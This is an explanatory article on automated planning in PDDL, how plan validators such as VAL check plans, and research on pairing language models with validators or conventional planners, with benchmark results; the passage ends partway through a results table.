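# Language model plans written in formal planning languages and checked by external validators

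## Planning problems, PDDL and what a plan validator checks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a known situation to a goal. Typical tasks are delivering parcels with a fleet of trucks, running a spacecraft's instruments, and moving objects with a robot arm. Since 1998, researchers have had a common notation for such tasks, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Drew McDermott and colleagues designed it for the first International Planning Competition so that different programs could compete on the same problems.

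Large language models can also write plans. Someone has to read a plan written in ordinary prose to judge whether it would work, but a separate program called a plan validator can check a plan written as a sequence of formally defined actions. The validator goes through the sequence and determines whether the actions can be carried out in order and whether they reach the goal.

People who build such systems disagree about how much of the planning the language model should do. Some want it to propose plans and have the validator reject the invalid ones. Others have it write the problem in PDDL and leave the search for a plan to a conventional planning program. Still others think the newest models plan well enough alone, with the validator as a last check. All three approaches depend on the same definition of a valid plan.

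### Facts, states and actions

Classical planning, the simplest form of the task, assumes that the planner knows the initial situation completely, that every action has exactly one outcome, that actions happen one after another and take no time, and that nothing else changes the world.

Under these assumptions, a planning problem has a set of objects, such as three blocks named a, b and c. Facts about the objects, such as "c is on a", are each true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. The problem gives one initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Facts the goal does not mention can be either true or false.

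An action o consists of three sets of facts. Its preconditions, pre(o), must all be true before anyone can take the action. Its add effects, add(o), become true, and its delete effects, del(o), become false. Taking the action in state s therefore leads to

new state = (s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o)

or in words, the state minus the deletes plus the adds. Whatever the action does not mention stays as it was. This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971.

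The order of the two operations matters when an action deletes and adds the same fact. Suppose a robot's "move" action deletes "the robot is in the origin" and adds "the robot is in the destination", and a plan moves the robot from the kitchen to the kitchen. The robot stays in the kitchen if the deletion comes first, but has no location if the addition comes first. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, delete first, as in the formula above. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, adds first but avoids the problem by not allowing an action to add and delete the same fact.

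A plan is a sequence of actions o₁, …, oₙ. Let s₀ be the initial state and let each sᵢ be the result of taking oᵢ in sᵢ₋₁. The plan is valid if pre(oᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i, and if every goal fact is in sₙ. So there are exactly two ways to fail: some action comes up when its preconditions do not hold, or the plan runs to the end and the goal is still unmet. (Bylander's paper is more lenient, and lets an action with false preconditions pass without effect. That is convenient in proofs. A validator rejects the plan.)

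### The domain file and the problem file

PDDL describes a task in two files. The domain file holds the domain model, which is common to all tasks of one kind. It defines the predicates, which are templates for facts, and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, initial state and goal of one particular task, so the same domain file can be used with thousands of problem files.

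The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. In its usual form it has four actions. In PDDL the action of picking a block up from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x))
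               (not (handempty))))
```

The question mark indicates a variable, and each "not" in the effect is a delete effect. "Clear" means that nothing is on the block and the hand is not holding it. The other three actions follow the same pattern.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | clear x, on-table x, handempty | holding x | clear x, on-table x, handempty |
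| put-down x | holding x | on-table x, clear x, handempty | holding x |
| stack x y | holding x, clear y | on x y, clear x, handempty | holding x, clear y |
| unstack x y | on x y, clear x, handempty | holding x, clear y | on x y, clear x, handempty |

Replacing the variables in these four templates with objects produces concrete actions. With three blocks, there are 18 actions: three pick-ups, three put-downs, six ways to stack one block on another and six ways to unstack one block from another.

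### One plan that works and one that does not

In the example problem, block c sits on block a, blocks a and b stand on the table, and the goal is to have a on b.

```
(define (problem c-on-a)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (on a b)))
```

In a valid four-step plan, the hand unstacks c from a, puts c down, picks up a, and stacks a on b. A validator starts from the six initial facts and updates them one action at a time.

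| Step | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. unstack c a | on c a, clear c, handempty | on-table a, on-table b, clear a, clear b, holding c |
| 2. put-down c | holding c | handempty, clear a, on-table a, clear b, on-table b, clear c, on-table c |
| 3. pick-up a | clear a, on-table a, handempty | on-table b, on-table c, clear b, clear c, holding a |
| 4. stack a b | holding a, clear b | on a b, on-table b, on-table c, clear a, clear c, handempty |

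The last state contains "on a b", so the plan is valid.

A planner might instead write a shorter plan: pick up a, then stack a on b. The validator checks whether "clear a", "on-table a" and "handempty" hold in the initial state. The last two hold, but the plan fails at its first step because c is on top of a, so "clear a" is false.

A checker that ignored the failed precondition and tested only the goal would accept the plan. Picking up a would add "holding a", and stacking it would add "on a b", making the goal true. The final state would also contain both "on c a" and "clear a", which cannot both hold of real blocks. A validator therefore has to check the preconditions at each step. It also has to test the goal, because a plan that stops after putting c down breaks no rule but leaves "on a b" false.

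Bylander uses the same starting arrangement with a larger goal (a on b, and b on c), a problem planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly. His version has no hand, and moving c from a to the table is a single action. The four-step plan above would therefore take two steps in his version, because a plan's length depends on the domain model.

### VAL

The most widely used PDDL validator is VAL, described in *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It originated in the third International Planning Competition in 2002, where planners produced several thousand plans that had to be checked for correctness. McDermott's earlier validator accepted only plain sequences of actions, but the competition used a new version of PDDL with numbers and with actions that take time and can overlap. According to *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003), an automatic validator became possible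 only because the organisers had first defined what the language means, and therefore what counts as a valid plan.

The tool then helped to spread that agreement. Howey and colleagues remark that few people read a formal semantics in detail and fewer understand all of it, whereas anyone can run a test plan through a program and look at the result. They add that a common checker is useful even among planners with proofs of correctness, since each proof is based on its own authors' interpretation of the language.

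VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans. It parses them, checks that each action's arguments have the right types, and then simulates the plan, as in the table above. In its simplest setting, it reports only whether a plan failed. A verbose setting shows which action failed and gives what Howey and colleagues call repair advice for unmet preconditions and goals. For the two-step plan above, the advice amounts to making "clear a" true.

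PDDL also allows preconditions with "or" and "not", and VAL's advice is more useful for these. VAL breaks the condition into parts. For an "and", it lists every false part, and for an "or", it lists the alternatives, at least one of which the planner must fix. In an example on VAL's web page, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, Bob may review a book if he has it and it is open, or if it is not worth reading. Bob has the book, but it is closed and worth reading, so VAL's advice is to make it open or make it not worth reading.

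The advice covers only conditions. It does not name an action that would clear a, or consider what else such an action would disrupt. Howey and colleagues point out that constructing a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning. They had human planners in mind, particularly those planning operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2, who would write a plan, read VAL's feedback and try again. Later work replaces the human in this loop with a language model.

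Checking a plan is harder when quantities change continuously. For example, a lander's battery drains and recharges while several activities run, and its charge must stay above a minimum at every instant, so checking the state before and after each action is not enough. VAL must determine whether the charge crosses the minimum at any point in an interval, which requires finding the roots of functions. Howey and colleagues did this for polynomials and certain exponential functions. VAL also has an option to assume that conditions too complex to check are satisfied, but its verdict then depends on that assumption.

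### Soundness, completeness and verified validators

A validator is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, and a planning system is sound if it never returns one. A system is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that never returns a plan is sound but not complete. Putting a sound validator behind any source of plans, even a random generator, makes the whole system sound. It doesn't make the system complete, because that depends on whether the source ever produces a valid plan.

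The version of VAL that Abdulaziz and Lammich examined was not strictly sound. It could confuse two different facts whose names formed the same string when run together. With objects called OA, OB, O and AOB, it could not distinguish "P OA OB" from "P O AOB", and the researchers used this flaw to build examples in which VAL accepted an incorrect plan. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition instances they tried. INVAL, a slower validator that Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the definition of PDDL more closely, failed to terminate on some inputs.

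These bugs are unusual. The one that made the validator accept an invalid plan did not appear on any of the competition benchmarks, and it occurs only with an unlucky choice of object names. But the checker is the only basis for trusting a plan, and the usual tests had not detected this fault.

Abdulaziz and Lammich proved a validator correct. They first defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can confirm every inference. The part of the definition that applies an action to a state takes 3 lines, compared with 75 in VAL and 23 in INVAL, so a human reader has a fair chance of seeing whether it is right. They then wrote an efficient checking program and proved that it outputs "valid" if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid by the definition. The program supports enough of PDDL to handle most of the competition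 benchmarks.

The verified program is reasonably fast. On 406 plans from a logistics domain, its slowest run took half as long as VAL's slowest. On the nomystery domain, its slowest run took about eight times as long as VAL's, though it accepted all 50 plans and VAL accepted only 37.

With a proof of this kind, one must still trust the parser that reads the PDDL files and the command line that prints the verdict, which Abdulaziz and Lammich say the proof does not cover. One must also trust Isabelle's core and the formal definition of PDDL, parts of which are open to question. For example, PDDL lets an object belong to "either" of several types, and existing validators seem to interpret one use of this differently, so Abdulaziz and Lammich left that use out. According to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025), verified validators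 now also exist for temporal planning, where actions have durations and can overlap.

### Why checking is easier than finding

To check the four-step plan, a validator looks up nine preconditions, makes eighteen changes to the state and tests one goal fact. The checking time generally grows in proportion to the length of the plan and does not depend on how many other plans were possible.

Unlike a validator, which checks one given plan, a planner has to search among many possible plans. Three blocks can stand on the table in 13 different arrangements, and ten blocks in 58,941,091. A problem with n facts has up to 2ⁿ states. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can decide the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that every other question decidable in polynomial memory can be translated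 into a planning problem.

The proof of the memory bound uses the fact that a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a plan that visited the same state twice could be shortened by cutting out the loop. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S to state T, the procedure tries every possible midpoint M and checks whether at most N/2 steps lead from S to M and at most N/2 from M to T. Halving 2ⁿ repeatedly gets down to single steps after n rounds, so the procedure only has to remember about n states at once, though it takes far too long to be practical.

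To prove the other half, Bylander translated Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into planning problems. Facts record which symbol is in each memory cell and where the machine is reading, and three actions imitate one step of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The translation needs only actions with two preconditions and two effects, so planning remains PSPACE-complete even when actions are this simple. Nearly all computer scientists expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but as Bylander notes, nobody has proved it.

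This describes the worst case over all domains, but finding a plan in Blocksworld is easy, because one can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Bylander showed that a class of problems that includes a slightly modified Blocksworld can be solved in polynomial time. In Blocksworld, only finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. So computational complexity does not explain why a system fails to find any plan for a handful of blocks.

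Checking a plan can also take a long time, because a short problem description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disc adds a few lines to the problem file and roughly doubles the length of the plan. Twenty discs need 1,048,575 moves, and a validator has to check all of them. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied problems in which every action has one precondition and one effect. Using a computer search, they found that a problem with only six facts can have a shortest plan of 39 actions.

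Checking a plan is fast relative to the plan's length, but not always relative to the size of the problem. This hardly matters when a language model writes the plan action by action, because writing the plan takes far longer than checking it.

### What a validator does not certify

When a validator rejects a plan such as "pick up a, stack a on b", the rejection means only that this plan fails. Another plan might still work, so even a thousand rejections would not show that the problem is unsolvable.

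Proving that no plan exists takes a different kind of evidence. Suppose the goal were to hold a and c at the same time. Trying all reachable states would show that this is impossible, but there is a shorter argument. In the initial state, exactly one of the facts "handempty", "holding a", "holding b" and "holding c" is true. Each of the four actions, taken when its preconditions hold, removes one of these facts and adds another, so exactly one is true in every reachable state. The goal requires two, so no plan can reach it. A program can check this argument by confirming that the property holds at the start, that every action preserves it, and that the goal contradicts it.

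Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed certificates of unsolvability for classical planning in 2017. Wang and Abdulaziz report that these certificates can stay short for large classes of problems. In the worst case, though, their length can be exponential in the size of the problem, and they note that this is unavoidable unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. A plan, by contrast, is usually short and is its own certificate, since executing it is enough to check it.

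A valid plan may contain unnecessary steps. If the hand in the example put c down, picked it up and put it down again before moving a, the validator would accept the six-step plan just as it accepts the four-step one. Showing that a plan is optimal means proving that no plan costs less, which is again a claim about all plans. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) does this with the same sort of argument as above, applied to pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. If the certificate shows that no plan costs less than 4 and a validator accepts a plan of cost 4, the two together prove that the plan is optimal.

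The validator checks a plan against the domain model and the problem file, but it doesn't check whether those files match the task. If the Blocksworld domain omitted "clear ?x" from the preconditions of pick-up, VAL would correctly accept the two-step plan as valid, even though a real robot arm following it would grab a block with another one on top.

### Obfuscation

The validator never uses the meaning of the words in the files. It compares symbols. One can therefore rename every predicate and action in a domain to something arbitrary, and as long as the renaming is consistent, the states, the valid plans and their lengths all correspond one to one. This is obfuscation, and the best-known case is Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with uninformative names. If pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack become act1, act2, act3 and act4, the valid plan from the example reads

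```
(act4 c a)
(act2 c)
(act1 a)
(act3 a b)
```

and a validator with the renamed files accepts it after exactly the same look-ups as before. A planner that searches through states has no harder a time either.

Obfuscating the names in a problem removes the help a solver gets from knowing what blocks and hands do, so it helps separate reasoning over the stated rules from familiarity with the words. Names matter for language models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates of Blocksworld step by step, and a model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every predicate renamed.

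## The view that the model should propose plans and a validator should decide

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had found the same sensitivity to names in earlier models and drew a general conclusion from it. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are good at guessing. It therefore recommends that the model propose plans and separate programs decide whether they are correct. The paper calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo, after satisfiability modulo theories, a method in which a general logic solver proposes solutions and specialised solvers check them.

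### Why the model should only guess

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model reconstructs likely text word by word from its training data. It can therefore produce an answer on almost any subject, but may get any detail wrong.

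Planning requires knowing which actions are available and ordering them so that no step interferes with another. Kambhampati thinks language models are good at supplying the knowledge but bad at the ordering, and that many claims that they can plan confuse the two. For example, a model's plan for a wedding may look sensible, but nobody tests whether it could be carried out exactly as written.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used a validator to check GPT-4's plans for 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 was given one worked example, and 34.3% of its plans were valid. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, 14% were valid. When the researchers obfuscated the names in Blocksworld, so that picking up a block became "attack" and unstacking became "feast", GPT-4's Blocksworld score fell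 to 4.3%. They also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a language model takes the same time to produce its next word however hard the question is, although hard problems need more computation than easy ones. A model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, but they respond that asking for such steps changes the original question. This response is weaker for today's reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering.

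The obfuscation results are better evidence, though they do not establish that language models cannot plan. They show that most of GPT-4's successes depended on familiar names, but later models may not depend on names to the same degree.

Kambhampati and colleagues also disagree with people who expect too little of language models. Some systems use the model only to translate a problem into a formal language for a conventional planner. Kambhampati and colleagues think this wastes most of what the model can offer, including its guesses about what a good plan might be.

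### One pass through the loop

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests. A traveller wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach in March for at most $1,400. The prompt contains this request, the available flights, rooms and restaurants, and a worked example of the required format. Real requests often leave out details, which the language model can help the user fill in before planning starts.

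GPT-4o-mini replies with a candidate plan, which lists a flight, meals, sights and a room for each day.

Each critic, a program that judges the plan, needs the plan in a particular form. VAL needs PDDL actions, while a budget check needs a list of bookings whose prices it can look up and add. A reformulator converts the plan into the form each critic needs. It can also be a language model, since language models are good at changing formats, and a syntax checker can confirm that the result is readable. In the travel example, the prompt already specifies structured data, so a format critic only has to confirm that nothing is missing.

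The plan then goes to the other critics. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether preconditions hold, whether times clash and whether there is enough money. VAL can be the hard critic for PDDL problems. In domains with a simulator, the simulator can be the hard critic. Soft critics judge style, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences or whether an onlooker would understand it. Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model act as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because its approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct.

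For the Myrtle Beach trip, the critics find that the room requires a longer minimum stay and that the breakfast on the third day is missing from the data or otherwise invalid. A controller combines the original request, the rejected plan and both faults into the next prompt, and GPT-4o-mini tries again. The loop stops when every critic accepts a plan or after ten rounds, the limit in this experiment.

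Critics can give more or less detailed feedback. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish four levels, which for this trip would look roughly as follows.

| Level | What the model is told |
|---|---|
| Rejection only | The plan does not work; try again. |
| First error | The room requires a longer minimum stay. |
| All errors | The room requires a longer minimum stay, and the third day's breakfast is invalid. |
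| Constructive suggestion | The same, with a proposed change, such as a room that accepts short stays. |

A constructive critic has to do some planning itself. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest building one from a partial planner, which would work out a piece of the plan or solve a simplified version of the problem. Later experiments address how much the extra detail in its feedback helps.

Besides passing criticisms on, the controller can take them in turn, have a language model summarise them, or change the prompt so that the model tries a different kind of plan. Changing the prompt matters most when the model keeps producing variations on the same mistake.

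### Where people come in

People take part in this system at two points. Once per domain, the language model drafts the actions, preconditions and effects of the domain model, and an expert corrects them. Once per problem, the user helps complete the request.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because reading and correcting one draft after another would take too much of their time and make the results hard to interpret. The difficulty in interpreting the results comes from what psychologists call the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but actually stopped tapping when his questioner's posture changed. A person who knows the right answer and keeps asking a language model to try again may unintentionally steer it toward that answer in the same way. For any such result, Kambhampati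 therefore asks who wrote the follow-up prompts, whether they contained new information about the problem, and who certified the final answer.

A person who does not know the answer may be no help in checking a model's plan. Valmeekam and colleagues compared 48 people who were given GPT-4's suggestions for a Blocksworld problem with 49 who worked alone, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those submitted it as their own plan.

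### What the loop guarantees

The soundness argument for a single validator extends to a group of critics. Suppose there are m hard critics, and critic i accepts a plan only if the plan has property Pᵢ. The loop returns a plan only when all of them accept it, so every plan it returns has all the properties P₁ to Pₘ. If these properties together are enough to make a plan correct, every returned plan is correct. Soft critics can cause more plans to be rejected, but they don't strengthen this guarantee.

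The argument depends on the critics checking everything that matters and on the reformulator translating accurately. If a language model translates a plan into PDDL and VAL accepts the translation, the guarantee applies only to the translation. The original prose plan could still be wrong, so it is safer to give the user the version that the critics checked.

Whether the loop finds a plan at all depends on the model. As a simplification, suppose each attempt has the same probability p of being valid and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one valid plan in k rounds is then

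1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten rounds, this gives about 65% if p is 10%, about 10% if p is 1%, and 0% if p is zero. Real attempts are not independent, since feedback can raise p from one round to the next and a model that repeats itself gains little from another round. But the formula explains why the loop helps most where the model already succeeds some of the time, and why a controller that varies the prompt can bring the system closer to completeness.

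### Blocksworld and Logistics with GPT-4

Valmeekam and colleagues ran an early version of the loop in 2023, with GPT-4 as the model and VAL as the only critic. In each domain, they picked 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed, and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 wrote its plans in ordinary English, and a program translated them into PDDL using fixed templates.

| Domain | Valid on the first attempt | Failed problems solved within 15 rounds | Average rounds when solved |
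|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34.3%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The 2024 position paper describes these results as GPT-4's performance improving to 82% and 70%. This understates them, because the 50 problems in each domain were ones GPT-4 had got wrong. If they were typical of its failures, the loop would have solved about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems and 74% of the Logistics ones. In obfuscated Blocksworld it would have solved only about 14%, because GPT-4 seldom produced a valid plan for VAL to accept. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the reasons VAL gave from the effect of having 15 more attempts.

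Another experiment in the same study tested whether GPT-4's plans were useful even when wrong. LPG, a conventional planner, starts from a given plan and repairs its flaws one by one. In Blocksworld it needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random plan of the same length. In Logistics the figures were 51.3, 77.5 and 144.4. So the wrong plans contained information about the right ones. With obfuscated names, GPT-4's plans no longer had an advantage over an empty plan (16.1 steps against 15.8).

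These figures describe a model from 2023, and newer models do far better in ordinary Blocksworld without any critic.

### Travel plans, meetings and calendars

TravelPlanner has no PDDL domain file, but its designers published code that checks each itinerary against explicit requirements, such as the budget, and common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant every day. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) turned these checks into critics and ran the loop for up to ten rounds on 180 requests.

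On this benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced acceptable itineraries for 0% of requests with a plain prompt and 0.6% with the best prompting method (0.7% according to the position paper). With the critics, it reached 5%, or 9 itineraries. GPT-4-Turbo improved from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from 8 itineraries to 37, but still failed on about four requests out of five.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with only some of the critics. It reached 2.8% with the common-sense critics, 1.6% with the critics for explicit requirements and 1.1% with the format critic alone. They take this as evidence that critics work well in combination. The results go in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence because the percentages correspond to only five, three and two itineraries.

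The researchers tested whether a language model could write the critics. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a description of each check and of the available data, and asked it for code. The code needed only small corrections, such as fixing a function call, to match the existing critics. The researchers could tell because they already had working critics to compare it with, which they would not have in a new domain.

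Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues then repeated the TravelPlanner experiment with newer models and added three tasks from Natural Plan, a benchmark of scheduling problems written in English. In Trip Planning, the model has to find a route through several cities with fixed stays and limited flights. In Meeting Planning, it has to schedule meetings with as many friends as possible in different places. In Calendar Scheduling, it has to find a time when everyone is free. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single prompt and then with up to ten rounds of the loop.

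| Task | Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip Planning | 1,600 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting Planning | 1,000 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar Scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every model improved on every task, but the results on the hardest problems were mixed. For trips through ten cities, GPT-4o solved none of 200 problems without the loop and six with it, while GPT-4o-mini solved none either way. For meetings with ten people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 11 of 100 to 32, a larger gain than it made on Meeting Planning as a whole.

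Changing how the loop searched sometimes helped a lot. When GPT-4o-mini had to suggest several candidate times in each round instead of one, it solved 87.4% of the calendar problems within ten rounds, up from 61.6%, though this takes many more attempts. In TravelPlanner, removing rooms from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out raised GPT-4o from 21.1% to 36.1% but made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini.

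The critics in these experiments were the benchmarks' own grading code, so the loop had ten attempts with access to the grader, while the single prompt had one attempt without it. This comparison fairly represents how the system would work where complete checks exist, but it is weak evidence about tasks for which someone can write only some of the checks.

A critic's usefulness depends on what it tests. The calendar benchmark's grading code accepted only one answer per problem, but some problems have several right answers, so Gundawar and colleagues had to change the code to accept all of them. In Meeting Planning, the critic they describe tests whether each meeting is possible but not whether the plan includes as many meetings as it could, so it can approve a schedule that is feasible but not the best.

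The Myrtle Beach itinerary has a similar oddity. Its room is called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute", and Pratt Institute is in New York. The benchmark's data place the room in Myrtle Beach, so the critics flagged only the minimum stay.

### Critics or a complete planner

Kambhampati and colleagues raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that a conventional planner, where one can solve the problem, may use orders of magnitude fewer resources than a language model in a loop. Later measurements by the same group support this. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran the planner Fast Downward on the 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved all of them, averaging 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8%, took 40 seconds per problem and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

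They answer that a planner limits what one can ask for. Someone has to state the whole problem in a language the planner accepts, and each planner supports only certain kinds of conditions. A critic can be any program that checks one aspect of a finished plan. Adding a requirement therefore takes only a new critic, whereas adding it to a planner may mean changing how the planner searches. In some real projects, such as planning for NASA missions, the most the available critics can do is report that they found no problem.

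Kambhampati and colleagues point to programming as a field with no ready-made solver, where people have always had to generate code and test it.

This is a good argument for tasks that planners can't represent, but the experiments did not use such tasks. Planners solve Blocksworld and Logistics easily. Gundawar and colleagues note that the travel and calendar tasks can be modelled as constraint satisfaction problems, and solvers exist for those too. The published results show that critics improve a language model's plans, but not that the loop is the best way to solve these problems.

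*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that external verifiers add considerably to development and computing costs, and reports that its prompting method can surpass systems that use them. Better prompting can raise the share of valid plans, but the user still needs a way to check which ones are valid.

The name LLM-Modulo is now also used for systems that work differently. *SokoBench* (2026), for example, uses it for a setup in which the model writes the problem file and a planner finds the plan.

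### Reasoning models as better guessers

In 2024, Kambhampati's group argued that language models cannot plan and that an external validator should check their plans. Reasoning models have made the first claim harder to defend. The second requires only that models still make mistakes, and the group has since emphasized it more.

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) acknowledge in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that newer models are clearly better at planning. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 solved nearly all of the group's standard Blocksworld problems and roughly half of the obfuscated ones, of which earlier models had solved almost none. The researchers call the new models "better generators", meaning that more of their guesses are right, but would still have them propose plans for an external validator to check.

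Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues had already tried this in 2024 on problems that were hard for o1-preview. These included Blocksworld problems that need at least 20 steps and Sokoban, a puzzle where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong push may be impossible to undo. Another was graph colouring, where the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The researchers ran up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if progress levelled off or costs grew too high.

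| Task | Problems | o1-preview alone | In the loop | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 110 | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 50 | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| Trip Planning, ten cities | 200 | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131 | $535 |

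The loop cost two to six times as much as a single attempt, but it solved more problems. The cost per correct plan fell from about $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld, hardly changed in TravelPlanner, and rose from about $6 to $8.50 in Sokoban. This comparison is biased in favour of o1-preview without a verifier, because its user would not know which plans were correct.

The smaller o1-mini gained much less from a verifier on the hardest planning problems, going from 0.9% to 10% in Blocksworld and from 10.9% to 12.7% in Sokoban. The verifier didn't make up for a weak generator. On easy tasks, though, a cheap model with a verifier could beat a better model without one. GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the calendar problems in 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

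Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam also use the framework to explain why reasoning models improved. Developers let a model generate many answers, check them automatically, and train the model to make the successful answers more likely. They see this as the same loop moved into training and call it "train time LLM-Modulo". Like the ordinary loop, it works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right to begin with. They expect the benefit to fade on problems larger than those used in training, so they would keep using the verifier after training.

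*interwhen* (2026), which cites the position paper, is a general framework that uses verification to steer reasoning models while they work on an answer.

Kambhampati rejects the idea that readers can judge a reasoning model's plans by checking its intermediate text for errors. He calls such text "mumblings", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In 2025 his lab replaced a model's correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct intermediate text still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer. If these results hold more widely, how sensible a model's explanation looks is weak evidence of whether its plan is valid.

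## The view that the model should write the problem and a planner should solve it

Many researchers think a language model should write down the problem and leave the search for a plan to a conventional planner, which can solve ordinary Blocksworld problems in a fraction of a second. They see no reason for the model to guess at plans when planners already search well. They would have it put the English request into PDDL instead, because that is closer to translation, which language models do well.

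Designs differ in how much the model writes. It may write only the problem file, both the problem and domain files, or a program that solves any problem in a domain.

### A given domain file: LLM+P

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the model the smallest of these tasks. A human expert writes the domain file once. For each new problem, GPT-4 receives an English description and, as an example, one simpler problem with its PDDL problem file. GPT-4 writes the new problem file, the planner Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

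One of their problems starts with a tower of five blocks, b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1 from top to bottom. The goal is to put b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. When GPT-4 wrote a plan directly, its second step put b3 on b5, and its fourth step tried to put b2 on b5 too. When it wrote a problem file without an example, it made up a predicate and left out the fact that b1 was on the table. With the example, it wrote a usable file, and Fast Downward found a 12-step plan.

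Liu and colleagues tested 20 problems in each of seven domains, with a limit of 200 seconds per search. The table shows how often each method produced a valid plan when GPT-4 had an example to follow.

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the problem file |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |
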